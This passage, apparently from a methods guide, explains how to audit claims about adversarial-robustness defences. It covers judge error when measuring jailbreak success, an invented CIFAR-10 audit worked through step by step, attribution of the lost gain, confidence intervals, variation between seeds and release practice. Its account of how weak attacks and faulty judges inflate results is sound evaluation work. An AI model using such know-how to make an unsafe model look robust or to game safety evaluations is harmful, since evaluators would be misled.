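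A judge can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Let α be the true success rate with one answer per request. Let the judge recognise a share t of the real successes and wrongly count a share f of the failures as successes. The expected measured rate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which α is 50% for two models and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. Working backwards, these figures imply that t is 90% and f is 30% for one model, and that t is 76% and f is 16% for the other. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both, but its mistakes create a gap of 14 points. If an auditor knows t and f for each model, the correction is

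$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f}$$

This gives 50% in both cases. Judges' error rates do differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook safe answers from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models. A defence may change the style of a model's answers, for instance by making them shorter or less coherent, so an auditor should estimate t and f separately for the defended and undefended models. This requires people to label a sample of answers from each.

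Repeated attempts increase the chance of a false success. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, independently each time, then a hundred harmless answers to one request will produce at least one false success 63.4% of the time. A judge that is accurate on single answers can therefore be useless when one success in a hundred answers is enough to count the attack as successful. In the experiment with a hundred answers per request, Nguyen and colleagues read the results and estimated the true success rate at about 42%, compared with 50% under the language-model judge and 100% under the keyword judge. Their estimate was informal and covered only 50 requests, but it makes the keyword judge's result very hard to believe.

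Even a perfect judge can't correct for badly chosen requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that the earlier comparison of 17 attacks had treated as harmful. Under the model provider's policy, answering was clearly prohibited for one request, borderline for seven, and clearly allowed for two. A defence that refused all ten would have scored perfectly, although at least two refusals would have been mistakes.

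## An audit worked through from claim to verdict

The claim and all the accuracies in this example are invented. A paper proposes a new defence for CIFAR-10 and reports 58.0% robust accuracy, against 50.0% for PGD adversarial training. Both figures come from PGD-20 at ε = 8/255 on all 10,000 test images, and the two networks have the same clean accuracy. An auditor corrects the comparison in three steps.

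| Comparison | New defence | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 58.0% | 50.0% | 8.0 |
| Baseline retrained under the new defence's recipe | 58.0% | 53.5% | 4.5 |
| Stronger attacks on both networks | 51.0% | 48.5% | 2.5 |
| Each network at its worst logit scale | 49.0% | 48.5% | 0.5 |

To match the recipes, the auditor retrains the baseline with the new defence's architecture, data, schedule, weight decay and early stopping. This adds 3.5 points to the baseline's accuracy, which is realistic, since Pang and colleagues added 3.47 points to the AutoAttack score of PGD adversarial training by changing weight decay alone.

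The auditor then runs AutoAttack on both networks, along with attacks designed for each, after checking that these attacks can find a planted adversarial example. Accuracy falls by 7.0 points for the new defence and 5.0 for the baseline, so the gain shrinks by only 2.0 points. Finally, the auditor repeats the gradient attacks with the logits multiplied by a range of factors, which lowers the new defence's accuracy by another 2.0 points and leaves the baseline's unchanged.

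### Dividing the lost gain between its causes

The audit removed 7.5 of the 8.0 points. With the steps in the table's order, 3.5 of them are attributed to the recipe, 2.0 to weak attacks and 2.0 to the logit scale. These shares depend on that order, and the full grid of recipe, attack and scale shows why.

| Attack and logit scale | New defence | Baseline, own recipe | Baseline, retrained | Gain over own recipe | Gain over retrained |
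|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, usual scale | 58.0% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| PGD-20, worst scale | 52.0% | 49.5% | 53.0% | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Stronger attacks, usual scale | 51.0% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Stronger attacks, worst scale | 49.0% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the auditor had corrected the scale before strengthening the attacks. After retraining, the gain would have fallen from 4.5 points to −1.0, and the stronger attacks would then have raised it to 0.5. The logit scale would account for 5.5 points instead of 2.0, and weak attacks for −1.5 instead of 2.0. The two corrections overlap because AutoAttack includes losses that the scale does not affect. If either correction alone would have let an attack succeed on an image, that image is counted under whichever correction comes first.

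Financial analysts have the same problem when they divide an investment result between several decisions. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example with two factors in which the one added first receives all the credit and the other none. No order is preferable in theory, as *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) points out, so a popular solution is to average over all of them. With k corrections there are k! orders, and the share of correction i, called its Shapley value, is

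$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \big(\text{fall in the gain when correction } i \text{ is made}\big)$$

The shares still add up to the whole difference, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains for economic forecasts. In the invented audit, averaging over the six possible orders gives 3.25 points for the recipe, 0.50 for weak attacks and 3.75 for the logit scale.

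An average, however, hides how much the corrections overlap. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (2012) separates what each change does alone from what the changes do in combination. Here, the recipe, attack and scale corrections would remove 3.5, 2.5 and 5.5 points on their own, a total of 11.5, which is 4.0 more than the actual fall. Attack and scale overlap by 3.5 points, and recipe and attack by 0.5. Readers can calculate either the average or this decomposition if the auditor publishes the full grid. The final gain is 0.5 points whatever the order of the corrections, so the verdict should rest on that figure.

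The grid could have another column for the new defence trained under the baseline's old recipe, which would show whether the claimed component helps in only one setting.

### When an image counts as robust

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly without an attack and after every attack the auditor ran on that network, at every logit scale. According to Carlini and colleagues, this rule also settles the common case where one defence looks better under one attack and its rival looks better under another. Although they say the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined score, a small difference matters when the remaining gain is half a point.

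According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack applies the rule efficiently by running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. This gives the same final score as running every attack on every image, but the records do not show how each attack would have done alone. To fill in the grid, the auditor has to run the attacks separately and save the result for each image.

Randomised defences need a modified rule, because they may misclassify an image by chance on one attempt. Croce and Hein ran each attack on these defences five times and, for each image, used the attack that did best on average.

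### Sampling error on the test images

If a network has robust accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At p = 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points for 10,000 images and 1.6 points for 1,000. If the auditor tested the two networks on separate sets of 10,000 images, the gain would have a standard error of 0.71 points and a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 ± 1.4 points.

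Testing both networks on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because most images are either robust under both networks or broken under both. Only images that are robust under one network and broken under the other affect the gain.

| | Robust under baseline | Broken under baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Robust under new defence | 4,500 | 400 |
| Broken under new defence | 350 | 4,750 |

Let b be the 400 images that survive only under the new defence, and c the 350 that survive only under the baseline. The gain and its standard error are

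$$\frac{b-c}{n} = 0.5 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.27 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is therefore 0.5 ± 0.54 points, or −0.04 to 1.04, which just includes zero. With the same proportions on 1,000 images, the interval would be 0.5 ± 1.7 points.

McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes for comparing two classifiers, uses the same two counts. Its statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c) = 2{,}500/750 \approx 3.33$, which is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

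An auditor who makes many comparisons needs a stricter significance threshold, because some differences will look significant by chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models, which makes 45 pairs, and divides 5% by 45 to get a threshold of about 0.1% for each pair.

These calculations do not account for slack or an unfair recipe. The published gain of 8.0 points would have passed any of these tests easily.

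### Variation between training runs

For fixed models that make no random choices, all the statistical uncertainty comes from the limited number of test examples, as *Safety Game* (2025) notes about its own method. The paired interval therefore applies only to these two trained networks. A paper usually claims that its training method is better, but another run of the same method would produce a slightly different network, and the interval does not account for that variation.

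For adversarially trained image classifiers, variation between runs is usually small. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports standard deviations under AutoAttack of 0.28 points for PGD adversarial training and 0.14 for its own defence, over five runs each on CIFAR-10. The corresponding figures in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) are 0.18 and 0.13 under PGD-100. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports 0.15 on a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which deals with attacks that change only a few pixels, reports somewhat larger standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs of each method.

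A baseline can score consistently across runs and still be too weak for a fair comparison. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, the baseline averaged 40.71% and the new defence 48.87%, a difference that the choice of seed cannot explain. But Pang and colleagues measured 48.51% for PGD adversarial training on what appears to be a similar network. Robust overfitting may explain the low baseline. In the paper's ℓ2 tests, the baseline's AutoAttack score was 61.88% at the end of training and 65.07% at its best checkpoint. The new defence also did better at its best checkpoint, so its ℓ2 lead shrank only from 6.19 points to 5.33.

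Other kinds of robustness can vary much more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and tried to prove, for 100 images per network, that no adversarial example existed within the budget. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.057 points for clean accuracy, but up to 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of that share reached 11.8 points. Eleven papers they surveyed had claimed gains of 2.04 to 9.85 points in provable robustness without giving confidence intervals. But Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained to make proofs possible might vary less.

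A single run can also rank two defences in the wrong order. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two methods that aim to stop attackers from retraining an openly released model for harmful purposes. In one test, the first seed gave harmfulness scores of 15.74 for RepNoise and 27.47 for BECON, where lower is better. Over three seeds, RepNoise averaged 32.33 and BECON averaged 25.55. In a second test, RepNoise's lead of almost 25 points on the first seed shrank to less than one point on average.

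In the invented audit, suppose that each method has a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs. The difference between one network of each kind then has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √2, or 0.35 points. Combining this with the sampling error of 0.27 gives

$$\sqrt{0.27^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.45$$

so the gain of the method is 0.5 ± 0.9 points. If the auditor trained five networks of each kind and the average gain stayed at 0.5, the interval would narrow to about ± 0.6. The calculation is rough because the two sources of error overlap, and because it treats the standard deviation between runs as known. When an auditor has to estimate that too, three runs are very few. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), which does not involve attacks, compares two variants over three seeds. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.622 to 0.822.

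The attack's randomness matters less if the attack is thorough. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.018 points. Carlini found that the one-step attack in DEEPSEC varied far more.

### Verdicts

The auditor can now compare the final interval with zero and with the claimed gain of 8.0 points.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example of a final result |
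|---|---|---|
| Gain confirmed | The interval is above zero and does not lie wholly below the claimed gain | 7.6 ± 0.9 |
| Gain reduced | The interval is above zero but wholly below the claimed gain | 2.5 ± 0.9 |
| Not distinguishable from zero | The interval includes zero | 0.5 ± 0.9 |
| Gain reversed | The interval is wholly below zero | −2.0 ± 0.9 |
| Not testable | The auditor cannot obtain a trustworthy result | No network or code, or attacks that fail their own tests |

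The verdict on the invented claim, "not distinguishable from zero", does not mean that the two defences are equally robust. To show that they are, the auditor has to choose the smallest difference that matters, then test whether the true difference is smaller. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses a pair of one-sided tests for this. At the 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% interval lies within the chosen limits. Even five runs of each method would give a 90% interval from about −0.02 to 1.02. With limits of one point either way, the audit would have shown neither a gain nor equality, because that interval includes zero and extends past the upper limit.

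Every verdict depends on the attacks available at the time, so the auditor should list them. A weak attack can still test a claim if it lowers the new defence's robust accuracy well below an established baseline's, because the adversarial examples it found are valid.

### The cheapest order of checks

The final gain does not depend on the order of the corrections, so an auditor can start with the checks that take the least effort and stop when the answer is clear.

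1. Read the paper. Compare the baseline's score with its accepted value, and check the norm, budget, pixel scale and clean accuracy.
2. Run the released network on unaltered images. This confirms its clean accuracy and reveals logits large enough to stall an attack.
3. Attack about 1,000 images with Auto-PGD and the DLR loss, then with cross-entropy at several logit scales. In Croce and Hein's survey of 49 networks, Auto-PGD with DLR alone scored below the published accuracy for 45. The figures were 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack.
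4. Run the full AutoAttack on the new defence and the published baseline. Croce and colleagues needed between 1.6 and 15.1 hours per network on one graphics processor. They also used a short targeted attack, with three target classes and 20 steps for each, whose results differed from the full test's by less than 0.5 points on average. That is close enough to check a gain of eight points, but not one of half a point.
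5. Retrain the baseline under the new recipe, first once and then with several seeds.
6. If a gain remains, test the attacks on a planted adversarial example and design an attack for the new defence. The attack in the paper is a poor substitute, since most of the published evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues tested were too weak.

If the new defence falls clearly below the published baseline at the fourth step, the auditor can usually stop, because a better recipe would only raise the baseline. In the invented audit, the new defence still leads the published baseline by 3.5 points (49.0% against 45.5%), so the auditor needs to retrain the baseline.

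### What authors need to release

Carlini and colleagues ask authors to publish their source code, an installation guide that covers all dependencies, the trained network, and a one-line script that runs the whole defence on an input. The network should be the one that produced the published figures, because results from attacking a different copy are not directly comparable with them. Authors should also state every attack setting, especially the number of iterations. Software versions can matter too, as Croce and colleagues found when changing the version of a common library altered an ImageNet network's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points.

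So that others can audit the recipe, authors should also release the training code and settings for both the baseline and the new defence, with the random seeds and the number of settings they tried for each. They should publish a list of which test images survived under each network. The list has only 10,000 yes-or-no entries per network, and with it anyone can make the paired comparison without repeating the attacks.

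Missing code makes audits much slower. When Athalye and colleagues examined the defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

RobustBench may remove a defence from its leaderboard if the authors never supply the trained network. An auditor could rebuild the defence from its description, but a low score might come from a mistake in the copy, so it would not refute the claim.
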